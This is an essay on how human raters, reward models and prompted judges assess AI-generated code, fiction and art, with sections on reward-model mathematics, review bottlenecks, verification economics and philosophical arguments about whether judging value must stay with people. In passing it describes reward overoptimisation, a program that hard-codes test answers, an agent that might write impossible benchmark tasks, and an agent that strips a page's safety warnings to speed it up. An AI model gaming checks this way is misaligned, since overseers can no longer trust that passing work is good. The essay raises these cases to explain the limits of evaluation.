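# Human judgement of AI-generated work, and whether models can learn to judge value

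## What judging value means and how generated work is judged

Evaluative judgement is the ability to decide how useful or good a piece of work is, and to say why. The term comes from research on higher education. *Developing evaluative judgement* (2018), by Joanna Tai and colleagues, defined it as "the capability to make decisions about the quality of work of oneself and others" and argued that universities should aim to develop it in their students. Generative models, which produce text, program code or images on request, have since made it a practical matter well outside universities. A model can write twenty versions of a short story in less time than a person needs to read one, and someone still has to decide which version, if any, is worth keeping.

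Developers already use models to make that decision also, and do so on a large scale. People disagree about what these models have learned.

Bearman, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Developing evaluative judgement for a time of generative artificial intelligence*, say that evaluative judgement requires an internal understanding of quality and the ability to apply it to a particular work. They count a judgement as good when the person can defend it by the accepted standards for that type of work, so a lucky guess about which essay is better would not qualify.

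### Usefulness and worth

A work's usefulness is how well it serves some purpose, and its worth is how good it is of its kind, whatever purpose it serves. The two often go together, but counterexamples are easy to find.

A script that renames one photographer's holiday pictures may be clumsy code, with the folder's name typed into it in six places, and still be exactly what the photographer needs, because they will run it once and delete it. A story that uses only three hundred common words is useful to someone in their first month of learning English, even if the plot is flat, while a superb novella is no use to that reader. An assembly drawing for a bookshelf succeeds if the buyer manages to build the bookshelf. A painting can be excellent without serving any identifiable purpose.

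A rater asked which of two outputs is "better" can answer on either basis, and the recorded answer won't show which one the rater used. The word "value" is also ambiguous. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models from people's preferences, points out that the technical literature uses "value" both for a numerical estimate of future reward and for a moral principle. The value of a poem or a program is neither of these.

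### What a program can check

A checkable criterion is a standard that can be applied without judgement. For example, if a model writes a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, another program can run the function on 15 and 20 and check whether it returns 5. Huyen (2025) uses this example in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* and recommends such checks wherever a task allows them. The most familiar are unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

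A program can pass all its tests and still be slow, fail on other inputs, or do the wrong job. One problem in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises from OpenAI, asks for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. All seven of its test cases use lists of five or six numbers. A solution that compares every pair of numbers will pass, but may need about half a trillion comparisons on a list of a million. A program that only stores the seven answers will also pass. Even a flawless solution can be the wrong program. If the person who asked for it wanted to find duplicate customers in a database, closeness between numbers may have been the wrong thing to measure. Running the tests cannot reveal that mistake, because they only check whether the program does what someone had already decided it should do.

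Bearman and colleagues include efficiency and conceptual elegance among the criteria for judging code. A timer can check efficiency once someone has decided how fast the code must run, but there is no equivalent test for elegance.

In fiction and art the checkable part is smaller. Bearman and colleagues give the example of a sonnet for a colleague's birthday. A model can follow the rules of rhyme and metre, but the person who asked for the poem still has to decide whether it "works". Lambert asked a 2025 OpenAI model for a short poem about a goldfish, once requiring every sentence to start with the letter g and once without that requirement. A few lines of code can check the first letters, but Lambert also thought the unconstrained poem was worse, and another reader might disagree.

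### Where judgement enters

Generated work is judged at three points: when developers train the generator (the model that produces the work), when a person or program selects among its outputs, and when someone accepts a result for use.

Best-of-N sampling uses a judge to select an answer. The generator produces N answers to the same request, the judge scores each, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This does not change the generator. If developers then train the generator on the top-scoring answers, the procedure is called rejection sampling, and the scores also influence what the model writes later. People's choices can be used for both selection and training. Midjourney, an image generator, shows users several pictures for each request, and Lambert reports that companies of this kind use records of which pictures people picked to train their models further.

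Deciding whether to accept a piece of work is different from choosing the best of several. Before merging code, buying a story or paying for an illustration, a maintainer, editor or client needs to know whether the work is good enough. They can't learn this from a ranking alone, because the best of four answers may still be bad.

### From comparisons to a score

Training needs a very large number of judgements in a form that an algorithm can use. For most open-ended work, developers start with pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two outputs for the same request and says which is better. People find this easier than scoring each output. Huyen observes that someone who couldn't give a song a score can still say which of two songs they like more. Some developers also record the strength of the preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but they usually reduce it to a win or loss before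 training.

Comparison is also unsuitable for some questions. Huyen imagines a user asking a model whether cell phone radiation is linked to brain tumours, and the model offering "Yes" and "No" for the user to choose between. The votes would show which answer people like, and a model that learned from them could become less truthful.

The next step turns wins and losses into scores. Developers take a language model and fit it with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a request and an answer. This is the reward model. They train it with a formula that goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952, which links the scores sA and sB of two works to the probability that a rater prefers A:

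P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Suppose the reward model gives story A a score of 1.2 and story B a score of 0.4. From the difference of 0.8, the formula gives a probability of about 0.69 that a rater will choose A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose A, the penalty is about 0.37. If the rater chose B, it is about 1.17, and the algorithm adjusts the model to narrow or reverse the gap between the two scores. After many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at values that predict the raters' choices as well as the model can.

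The probability depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 0.69, and no point on the scale marks "good enough". Two dreadful stories can score 1.2 and 0.4. Lambert similarly notes that the answer a rater chose is often only better than the one beside it, not correct or good in any absolute sense. The formula also assumes that every work can be ranked on a single scale. If raters tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce that pattern. The reward model also gives the same scores whether 0.69 describes one rater who wavers or a population in which 69% firmly prefer A and the rest just as firmly prefer B.

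### How training uses the score

Once trained, the reward model takes the raters' place. The generator answers a large set of requests, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle can run for thousands or millions of batches, and raters never see most of the answers. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the generator drifts from a frozen copy of itself made before this stage, partly to guard against overoptimisation, in which real quality falls while the score keeps rising.

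The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the learned score as a surrogate for the true reward and points out that developers train the reward model to predict the outcome of comparisons but then use it to steer a generator. This mismatch may leave the generator worse than it could have been. Where a checkable criterion exists, developers can skip the reward model and reward the generator directly for passing tests or reaching a known answer. That option has made mathematics and programming attractive subjects for training, but it isn't available for judging whether a story is good.

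### Prompted judges and rubrics

The two common types of model judge are reward models and ordinary language models. An ordinary language model receives written instructions, a request and two answers, and replies with its reasons and a verdict. Lambert reproduces the instructions from MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chat models. Under these instructions, the judge should consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and should not favour an answer for its length or for coming first. Developers use these verdicts to compare finished models and to replace human comparisons in training data. Constitutional training, for example, uses verdicts from a model whose instructions include a written principle.

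Much of the appeal of using models as judges is their low cost. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and a model's comparison costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy with little systematic bias, while model comparisons have little noise but more bias. Collecting more data averages out noise but doesn't reduce bias.

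A prompted judge still needs a description of what to look for, and the short name of a criterion is a poor description. Huyen found that three widely used software tools each offered a criterion called "faithfulness", meaning how well an answer sticks to the material supplied with the question. The tools used different scales (1 to 5, 0 or 1, and yes or no) and gave the judge different instructions, so their scores are not comparable.

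Rubrics are an attempt to be more exact. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or a model uses to score a work, often with weights so that the scores add up to one number. One of Lambert's examples is used to score responses to a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition on ancient mysteries. Five of its ten items are tagged as hard rules. One of these requires exactly five artefacts, which is close to something a program could count. Another requires the response to convey "a sense of intrigue and mystery", which takes judgement to apply even though it is tagged as a hard rule.

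It also matters who writes the rubric. In many training set-ups, a language model writes a new one for every request. *QQJ* (Veysi, Shamsinejadbabaki and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes that human experts write the rubric and score a small set of examples with it, and that a model calibrated on those examples then score everything else. But a rubric may not capture all of an expert's judgement. Bearman and colleagues cite the education researcher Sadler, who argued in 1989 that assessors combine overlapping criteria into a single impression, "not by means of a formal rule". They add that novices rely on set criteria, and that judgement becomes more holistic with expertise.

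### Measuring agreement between raters

Every method that learns from raters depends on how far the raters agree, and raw percentages overstate this. Two people who approve or reject stories by tossing coins will agree half the time. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the observed rate of agreement and pe is the rate expected by chance. If two editors agree on 70% of stories where chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.20 divided by 0.50, or 0.4, which means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means the raters always agree.

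The correction for chance lowers the score most when one verdict is much more common than the other. If two editors each reject 90% of submissions, they would agree on 82% of them by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 for joint rejections plus 0.1 × 0.1 for joint acceptances). An observed agreement rate of 85% would then give a kappa of only about 0.17.

Kappa measures consistency, and consistent raters can still be wrong. Two editors who both reject every story told in the second person will agree strongly on a mixed pile of submissions, whether or not those stories are bad.

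### Three meanings of "learning to judge value"

People who argue about whether a model has learned to judge value often have different abilities in mind.

The most modest sense of judging value is predicting raters' verdicts. A developer can test this by withholding some comparisons from training and counting how many the reward model gets right. Success shows that the model has found features that correlate with the raters' choices, but not which features those are or whether the raters chose well.

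Independent judgement is the ability to judge soundly in cases unlike any that raters have judged. Suppose raters compared only stories of under a thousand words. High accuracy on more stories of that length would be no evidence that the model could judge a novel, because it may be relying on a feature, such as a neat final twist, that goes with quality in very short fiction but matters little in a long book. Testing for independent judgement is harder than testing for prediction because the tester needs a way other than raters' verdicts to establish which novel is better.

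Internalised judgement is judgement that guides what a model does when no external score is at stake. When a programmer asks for a review, a coding model might correctly object to a function that does four jobs at once, then write a similar one in its next task. Sound reviews, even of unfamiliar code, therefore don't establish that the model applies the same standards to its own code when nobody is grading it. Similarly, a model's accurate predictions don't show that it has independent judgement.

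## How human review limits the use of generated code, fiction and art

Suppose a programmer spends half of each day writing code and the other half reviewing it. If a model makes the writing ten times faster but reviewing takes as long as before, a day's work takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of a day, so output rises by a factor of about 1.8. Even if the writing took no time, output would only double.

When different people write and review, work that exceeds the reviewers' capacity waits in a queue. If a team submits 20 changes a day and its reviewers can handle 12, the queue grows by eight a day and reaches 40 after five days. The reviewers would need more than three days to clear it even if nobody submitted anything new. The queue keeps growing until the team hires reviewers, submits less, reads less carefully or accepts some changes without human review.

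Rejections use up reviewing time too. If reading a change takes 30 minutes and reviewers accept half of what they read, each accepted change takes an hour of review. If they accept one in ten, it takes five hours. A generator that produces more work of lower average quality can therefore add to reviewers' workload without increasing the amount of work they accept.

### Why firms use work that nobody has checked

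Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built an economic model around this imbalance. Verification in their sense is broader than running tests, because it includes working out whether a result does what someone actually wanted. Each task i has a cost to automate, cA, and a cost to verify, cH:

cA(i) = i / K

cH(i) = w × t(i) / S

In the first formula, K is the amount of computing power, and harder tasks have a higher i. In the second, w is an expert's wage, S is the expert's experience, and t(i) is the time before anyone can tell whether the result was right. That time is milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for a venture capital investment. As K grows, the cost to automate falls towards zero. The cost to verify doesn't fall with it, although better monitoring tools could shorten t(i).

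A firm automates a task when that costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to verify the result when that costs less than some budget, B. Catalini and colleagues name the four combinations:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top row. Tasks in the right-hand column then enter the runaway risk zone, where agents can do the work cheaply but checking it is too expensive for anyone.

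A firm may still profit from using such work. Suppose a check costs $200 and would prevent $500 of expected harm. The check is worth making, but if customers and the public would bear four fifths of the harm, it saves the firm only $100, so the firm does better by skipping it. Catalini and colleagues derive the general result that a firm verifies less than would be best for everyone when it bears less than the full cost of its mistakes. Strict liability or compulsory insurance would make more checks profitable for firms.

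The cost of verification may even rise. People gain experience by doing the work that agents now take over, so in the model their experience, S, shrinks as they practise less. If S halves and wages stay the same, each check costs twice as much.

Using one model to check another's work could reduce the need for human review, and it gets cheaper as computing does. Catalini and colleagues warn that the two models may share blind spots, in which case a firm would record more verified work while more mistakes got through. They assume these shared blind spots, so their warning is only as strong as the evidence that the two models fail on the same cases.

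### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told staff to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which colleagues can examine before someone merges it. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools, so it was an unusually favourable place to try this. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from the company, using records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

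The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not have caused all of that rise. To estimate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that output rose by a factor of 1.46, but they caution that developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

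The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Over the same period, the share that an automated reviewer examined rose from about 19% to about 84%, overtaking human review soon after the announcement. Most of the decline in human review was in reviews with written comments, which fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. The share that people approved without comment stayed near half.

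These figures imply that for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, people commented on about 39 and left about 11 entirely unreviewed. By April 2026, that 100 had grown to 310, of which people commented on about 65 and left about 99 unreviewed. The number with a human comment therefore grew about 1.7-fold, not much faster than the number of reviewers. This suggests that each reviewer's capacity for detailed review hardly changed, though comments are an imperfect sign of attention because reviewers can read carefully and approve without commenting.

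The company got past the limit on how much its reviewers could check by no longer requiring a person to review everything. Human review therefore limits how much work people can vouch for, but it limits total output only where an organisation requires it. Pull requests that still received a commented review were slow to merge. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of them took at least about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

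What the company lost is less clear. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the checks would miss a design that makes next year's changes harder, or a working feature that no customer wanted. The added pull requests were larger than before and included proportionally more features and bug fixes, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting up their work to reach the target. He and colleagues state that none of their checks measures the value of the added code.

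Human review of agent-written code may be increasing in public projects. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined agent-written pull requests on GitHub. Over half of those merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, similar to the share for pull requests written by people. This result depends partly on definitions. If a developer asks an agent for a change and then approves it, the approval could count as an independent review or as an author approving their own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice determines whether agents' pull requests get more or less independent review than people's.

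### Code that passes its tests

Tests can do part of a reviewer's job. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real programming problems from open-source projects, and an agent solves a problem when its patch (its proposed change) passes the associated tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined whether such patches were good enough to use. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four experienced maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-generated patches.

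METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench, after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests* puts the share at half to two thirds, depending on the model, and notes that the researchers mixed in human-written patches as a baseline.

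If half of the patches that pass the tests are unacceptable, a maintainer who looks only at passing patches still has to read two, on average, to find one worth merging. The tests remove some of the bad patches before a person sees them, but a person still has to decide which of the rest to merge.

METR doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and they had one attempt at each patch, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests were merged about as often as others of similar size. The two results are compatible because developers at that company could correct an agent's work before and during review, and the company had also loosened its review.

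### Whether people should review agents' code at all

Some developers want to remove people from the process. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that humans must not review code, and some researchers have announced the end of code review. By contrast, OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, a volunteer-run operating system project, require a person to review every pull request, citing security and the need for someone to be responsible. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) describe both camps in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* and note that much of the argument comes from vendors, standards bodies and social media.

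Code review finds defects, spreads knowledge of the codebase through a team and gives newcomers a way to learn. Someone also has to decide whether a change is a good idea, even if it works. An automated reviewer that finds as many defects as a person could replace that person if finding defects were the only purpose of review.

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 there. Of those who answered a set of questions about how reviewing had changed, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Fifty-six percent said they now spend more effort checking that a pull request addresses the right problem. Automated review makes some of this shift possible by clearing away small faults. Interviewees also said they were pushed into it because the number and size of pull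 requests left them no time for anything else.

Half of the respondents said review had become less useful for learning new ways to code, while 28% disagreed. This fits the loss of experience in Catalini and colleagues' model, though these answers are opinions about learning, not measurements of skill.

Evidence that automated review reduces people's workload is weak so far. Developers in the survey who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. The tools may still help, since the developers with the most to review may be the most likely to try them. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 GitHub projects. In those projects, using AI agents in review was associated with faster decisions under some patterns of adoption, but not with better review quality.

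Agarwal and colleagues studied the dispute by gathering blog posts and Reddit threads about code review, labelling a sample of 3,100 with the help of language models, and building a causal theory from them. They conclude that AI could improve or damage software depending on how a team organises its reviews and how much expertise its members have. The theory is based on what practitioners write in public, which may differ from what they do, and they offer it as a set of hypotheses to test. It explains how both camps could be describing their own experience accurately. A team may lose little or a great deal by dropping human review, depending on whether it has thorough tests and an experienced engineer writing the specifications.

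### From code written to software used

People also limit output after a change has been merged. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which complete a task on their own.

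Developers who used all three made 180% more commits (saved bundles of related changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The gap was wider for interactive agents alone, which raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work that people still do at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what comes out of one stage and the human effort needed at the next. An elasticity this low means that more of one input can barely make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified, single-stage version of the formula gives equal weight to generated material X and human effort H:

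output = (½ × X⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of generated material (X) and human effort (H) both start at 1, output is 1. Raising X to 10 while H stays at 1 increases output to about 1.26. Raising X further adds almost nothing, because output cannot exceed about 1.26 unless H also rises. This limit is much tighter than the one in the example of the programmer's day, where output could at most double.

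Only part of the gap is due to review. Generated code may use more lines for the same job, and a team can put more changes into each release. With all three generations of tools, pull requests rose 2.5-fold and releases 1.3-fold. Much of the loss therefore occurs between those two stages, which is where review happens, but also where people decide whether a product is ready and worth releasing.

Users make the next judgement. Demirer and colleagues tracked new applications on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications has increased since mid-2025, sharply on the Apple and Chrome stores but hardly at all on SourceForge. Yet total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share failed to reach even a modest audience. The additional applications may be poor, or people may need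 longer to find the good ones. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and ratings and downloads are only indirect evidence of quality.

### Fiction and pictures

Some art forms take much longer to judge than others. Someone who spends two seconds on each picture can look over 40 generated pictures in 80 seconds. Reading 40 stories of 4,000 words each would take the same person more than ten hours at 250 words a minute. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely used generative systems were in areas where people can check a result within seconds, such as images, chat and short pieces of code.

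Some judgements take more than a first look. An art director choosing a book cover can reject most of 40 generated pictures at a glance, but still has to decide whether any of the remaining three suits the book, matches the rest of the series and will print well. Generating another 400 pictures makes the initial sorting longer and may not make the final choice any easier.

Magazine editors also reject stories much faster than they accept them. Suppose an editor receives 100 stories, rejects 90 after a minute each and reads the other ten to the end at 16 minutes each. That takes 250 minutes. If 200 generated stories then arrive, all bad enough to reject within a minute, the total rises to 450 minutes and the magazine gains nothing to print. If the editor instead reads each generated story for five minutes before rejecting it, because the writing is slightly better, the total is 1,250 minutes.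 Better imitations of good fiction can therefore take up more of an editor's time than obvious failures.

Editors have already faced such floods. In February 2023, the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily closed to submissions after a surge of machine-written stories.

No editor has to read a self-published book before an online bookshop sells it, so readers have to judge its quality themselves. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality declined. If readers spend the same total time on new books as before, the average new title now gets a third of the attention. There may still be more good books in total, but readers have to find them among three times as many titles.

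The same literature review covers pictures. Goldberg and Lam (2026) found that supply on a stock-image marketplace grew substantially and that established contributors were displaced. Zhou and Lee (2024) found comparable effects on an image-sharing platform. Both market studies show that a picture can be approved by the person who generated it and still have to compete for the attention of buyers and viewers, but neither measures how long people take to choose a picture.

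### Directing the work before it exists

For help with review, Newman and colleagues' respondents gave the highest ratings to better support from their organisation and to moving some of the work to an earlier stage, for example by having authors check their own changes before submitting them. People can apply their judgement even earlier, before the generator produces anything. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in creating benchmarks for AI research agents, a task with no set procedure.

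The creator of a benchmark has to choose what is worth measuring and devise tasks that measure it. Li and colleagues gave this job to an agent running Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta. The agent made ten tasks, saw how two models performed on them, and revised the tasks over ten rounds. Lower scores for the models solving the tasks are better in this experiment, because a benchmark on which every model does well can't reveal what models still fail to do.

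An agent could also lower the scores by writing impossible tasks. To prevent this, Li and colleagues used Muse Spark as a model judge to assess whether each version was correct, feasible and useful, and whether it measured what it was supposed to. In one run, the judge found the version with the lowest score so far infeasible, so the agent had to go back to an earlier version.

Claude Opus 5 had no part in creating the benchmarks, and Li and colleagues used it as an outside solver on the best version from each run:

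| Benchmark | Human direction | Claude Opus 5 score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice of subject | None | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench | One sentence | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed, with selected sources | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | One sentence | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench | Detailed, with selected sources | 84.4 |

Rebuttal Bench tests whether a model can identify when a scientist's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. Graveyard Bench tests whether a model avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed.

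The drop from 98.0 to 65.9, the largest in the table, is a poor measure of what human direction adds. The unaided result comes from a single run in which the agent chose its own subject, and it may have chosen an easy one. The two Rebuttal Bench scores, which differ by about 17 points, are easier to compare because the subject is the same. But the people who gave detailed instructions also supplied a curated set of sources, so the difference can't be attributed to the instructions alone.

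Li and colleagues had an agent develop SilentTrain Bench, which tests whether models can repair code that runs without errors but gives worse results than it should. After five rounds, they split the run into two copies with the same subject, sources and agent. One copy continued alone, and the other received human advice to set tasks that take several hours, build them from complete source files, and grade repairs by how the code behaves. Muse Spark scored 88.1 on the version made without advice and 64.2 on the version made with it. Another model, which had not been used to give the agent feedback, scored 83.8 and 48.8.

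This is good evidence that a few specific suggestions from an expert can rescue a stalled project, although it comes from one split run with ten tasks in each benchmark. It is weaker evidence about worth, because a model made the formal assessment of the benchmarks' usefulness. Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve, but for now they call deciding which problems are meaningful "a judgment we do not yet know how to delegate".

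## The view that judging value must stay with people

Li and colleagues describe a gap that better models might close. Other writers argue that some of the judging should stay with people even if that happens. They hold that a judge must experience the work, have something at stake, be able to mean something by a choice, or have the authority to say what counts. Someone can accept any one of these reasons and reject the rest.

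### Experience

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant argued that a judgement of beauty rests on the pleasure a person feels in attending to an object, and that no list of the object's properties can prove the judgement right. He imagines a young poet who still believes his poem is beautiful after the public and his friends have told him otherwise. Their verdict may give him reason to look again, but Kant thinks he should change his mind only when he sees the fault himself.

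Kant thought that someone who calls a poem beautiful expects everyone else to agree, whereas someone who says they like a certain wine speaks only for themselves. He also thought the pleasure we take in a beautiful thing has to be disinterested, which means it can't depend on wanting to own or use it.

Richard Wollheim named the acquaintance principle in the 1980 edition of *Art and Its Objects*. It holds that a judgement of aesthetic value must rest on one's own experience of the object, and that one person can pass it to another only within very narrow limits. Someone who has read forty reviews of a novel without reading the novel can report that critics admire the ending, but it would be odd for them to call it beautiful.

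A model judge has at least processed the novel's words, but if it felt nothing in doing so, it still fails Kant's condition. The argument therefore depends on models having no experiences, which is disputed. Kant also held that judging whether a thing is good for some purpose requires a concept of the purpose and no special pleasure, so the argument doesn't rule out a model judging whether a script renames the photographer's pictures correctly.

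People nevertheless learn a lot about the value of works they haven't experienced. Someone who has never been to India can know that the Taj Mahal is beautiful, and someone who picks a film because three trusted critics praised it usually has good evidence that it's worth seeing. If people can gain this knowledge from testimony, a model trained on millions of people's responses might pass it on as a well-read friend does.

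Robert Hopkins, in *How to Be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony* (2011), separates two positions that could support the principle. One is that testimony cannot provide knowledge of aesthetic value. The other is that it can, but that a norm forbids people to settle their own aesthetic judgements that way. The second is easier to defend because it fits the Taj Mahal example, in which the person who stayed at home knows that the building is beautiful but hasn't judged it. But a defender who relies only on the norm gives up the claim that a judge without experience will get the answer wrong.

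A better reply is that nobody has reviewed a story that a model wrote a minute ago, so there is no testimony about it to pass on. A model judge would have to infer the story's worth from features that pleased people in other stories, and Kant denied that any rule lets us infer beauty from features. The reply depends on Kant being right about this. David Hume, who looked for a standard of taste in the joint verdict of practised critics, was more hopeful that experience could reveal which features please.

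### Stakes

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning from judgement. A system reckons when it manipulates representations without understanding what they represent. Judgement, in a definition Melanie Mitchell quotes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and suited to the situation. A judge in this sense knows that a description of the world can be false, and cares when it is.

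*Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) reproduces an example from Smith's book in which a computer copies a file to a USB stick. Just before the copying starts, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the computer writes the file to the trickster's stick. Smith's complaint is that the computer cannot distinguish "whatever stick is in the drive" from the particular stick its user meant. A person might also be fooled, but on discovering the swap would know that the file had gone to the wrong place. Smith says that a judge "defers" to the world, meaning that when a description disagrees with the world, the judge has to revise the description.

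The same gap can appear when a model reviews code. Suppose someone asks for a web page to load faster, and a programming agent removes the page's safety warnings to speed it up. A reviewer that only compares the change with the request will approve it. Judgement in Smith's sense would require the reviewer to ask what the page is for, and to care that it no longer serves that purpose.

Mitchell, a computer scientist and friend of Smith's, says reckoning systems have won gold medals in mathematics competitions and can write complex code. But she thinks Smith is still right that no approach to AI has begun to deal with judgement. Chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires, she says, but they have no self for which anything is at stake. She presents this as her own view and doesn't describe a test that would settle it.

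In *The Taste Essay*, Venkatesh Rao also argues that taste requires stakes, but social ones. He defines taste as making aesthetic choices that someone doesn't want you to make. Connoisseurs therefore don't have taste, because they apply inherited standards and lose nothing by doing so. Tests of connoisseurship check whether a person can identify a wine, or whether their rankings correlate with those of a respected magazine. Developers test model judges in much the same way, by measuring agreement with raters. Rao expects machines to match human connoisseurs as long as they can match human senses, but thinks they would have to suffer real consequences for their choices before anyone could teach them taste. A machine might one day meet that condition.

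A judge with nothing at stake can still be right, which is a problem for the view that judgement requires stakes. A chess program has nothing to lose, yet it assesses positions better than any grandmaster. Some stakes make people worse judges, which is why music competitions stop teachers from scoring their own pupils. Smith can accept the point about competitions, since the judge he describes is dispassionate about who wins and cares only about getting it right. But many human verdicts don't meet that standard either. A tired reviewer who approves the last change of the day without reading it is not exercising judgement in Smith's sense. Someone choosing between that reviewer and a model would want to know how often each makes mistakes and how much harm those mistakes do.

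A defender can answer that chess is a special case because its rules settle what counts as winning. Mitchell thinks models still can't deal reliably with "Everything Else", a label she takes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, opens a last door with that label, and finds himself outside. On this account, caring about the outcome makes a judge look again when a standard no longer fits the case, as with the faster web page.

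This reply turns the argument into a testable prediction. Judges without stakes should do badly in unfamiliar cases where meeting the written standard doesn't serve its purpose, and a model that kept succeeding in such cases would be evidence against the prediction. A defender could insist that even this model was only reckoning, but the dispute would then be about whether the model understood its verdicts or could take responsibility for them, rather than whether they were sound. Keer has a related difficulty with the book, and can't tell how far Smith is sketching a specific mechanism and how far he is offering a broad vision. Until that is clear, it's hard to say what a machine would have to do to count as judging.

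### Choice and intention

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) proposes in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* that art results from making a lot of choices. By his deliberately rough count, a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices, and a hundred-word prompt takes about a hundred. A model that writes the story from the prompt has to fill in the other 99% of the choices. Chiang thinks it can do this by averaging the choices of other writers, which produces bland prose, or by imitating one writer, which produces derivative prose.

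Chiang argues that small choices matter as much as large ones. He doubts that a good thriller would be as entertaining if someone replaced every sentence with another that meant the same.

The choices also have to be someone's way of communicating something. During the 2024 Olympics, Google showed a commercial in which a father uses its Gemini model to write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. Google withdrew it after viewers objected. Chiang points out that a letter the girl wrote herself would probably have looked like countless others, but it would have mattered to her and to the athlete because it was heartfelt, even if it wasn't eloquent. A judge who saw only the two letters might well prefer Gemini's.

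Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, replied that AI art is real, though not revolutionary, and noted that Chiang is claiming more than that the outputs are often poor. Readers can check with each new model whether its writing is still bland. But Chiang also holds that a model cannot make art because it doesn't mean anything by its choices, and on his account this would remain true even if readers came to love the results.

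Neither claim is directly about judging. Critics judge novels without having written one, and people can find beauty in a coastline that nobody made. A model that means nothing by its own poems might still recognise a good poem by someone else.

One answer is that making art is partly judging. Chiang describes how the film director Bennett Miller used the image generator DALL-E 2, repeatedly revising its pictures and producing more than 100,000 images to get the 20 he exhibited. Chiang accepts that a person who directs a generator with very fine control can deserve to be called an artist, and much of Miller's control lay in deciding what to reject. But this only supports the claim that an artist has to judge, and someone who isn't an artist might still be able to judge art.

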